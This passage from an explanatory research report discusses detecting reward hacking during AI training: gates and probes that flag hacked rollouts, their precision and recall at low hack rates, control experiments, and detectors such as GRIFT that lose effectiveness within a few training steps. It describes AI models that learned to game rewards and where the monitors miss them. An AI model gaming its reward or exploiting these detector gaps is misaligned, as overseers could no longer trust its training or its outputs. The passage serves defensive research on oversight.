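- The gate became less reliable when the researchers increased the number of supervisors in a grid from one to ten, although the change was purely visual.

The gate also can't reject a hack that already scores well under its estimates, such as collecting bonuses that the designers included by mistake. With the gate, training on the simulated robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long, even though the method checked only transitions with unexpected rewards. Training two copies of a large language model for every suspicious rollout would be far less practical. The comparison might be practical for whole batches or datasets, but this study did not test that.

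### Testing a gate before and during training

The confounded steering-vector experiment shows why a developer should test a gate on good and bad rollouts from the same model. Wong and colleagues' probe, trained on real hacks, worked well as a penalty but could have a milder form of this problem. Its training data came from the original model and three models that had learned to hack. If most honest answers came from the original model and most hacks from the other three, the probe may have partly learned to tell the models apart.

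On test data from the same sources, that probe had 92% precision, 92% recall and 93.5% accuracy, which implies that about 40% of the test answers were hacks and that the probe flagged about 5.5% of the rest. If only 1% of rollouts were hacks, its precision would be about 14%. Developers should therefore calculate precision at the rate of hacking they expect during training, including its first steps.

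Precision is easy to check during a run. Reading 100 randomly chosen flagged rollouts gives an estimate usually within 10 percentage points of the truth. Recall is much harder to check because the missed hacks are mixed in with honest rollouts. With the running detector, if 1% of rollouts are hacks, a developer would have to read about 8,500 unflagged rollouts to find 50 missed hacks.

A placebo direction can show that a test is too easy. Routing experiments also need a run with no gate, because deleting an adapter can reduce hacking by itself. Flagging random rollouts at the same rate as the detector would show whether the detector's choices matter.

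These tests need repeating as the model changes, even if the detector has no effect on the reward. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues tried simpler probes that averaged over the answer or used only its last token. These probes were very sensitive to length and lost accuracy as the model's answers grew longer, so they switched to a probe that learns which tokens to focus on. How often to retest depends on how fast the behavior spreads. On the math problems, GRIFT stopped working within five training steps.
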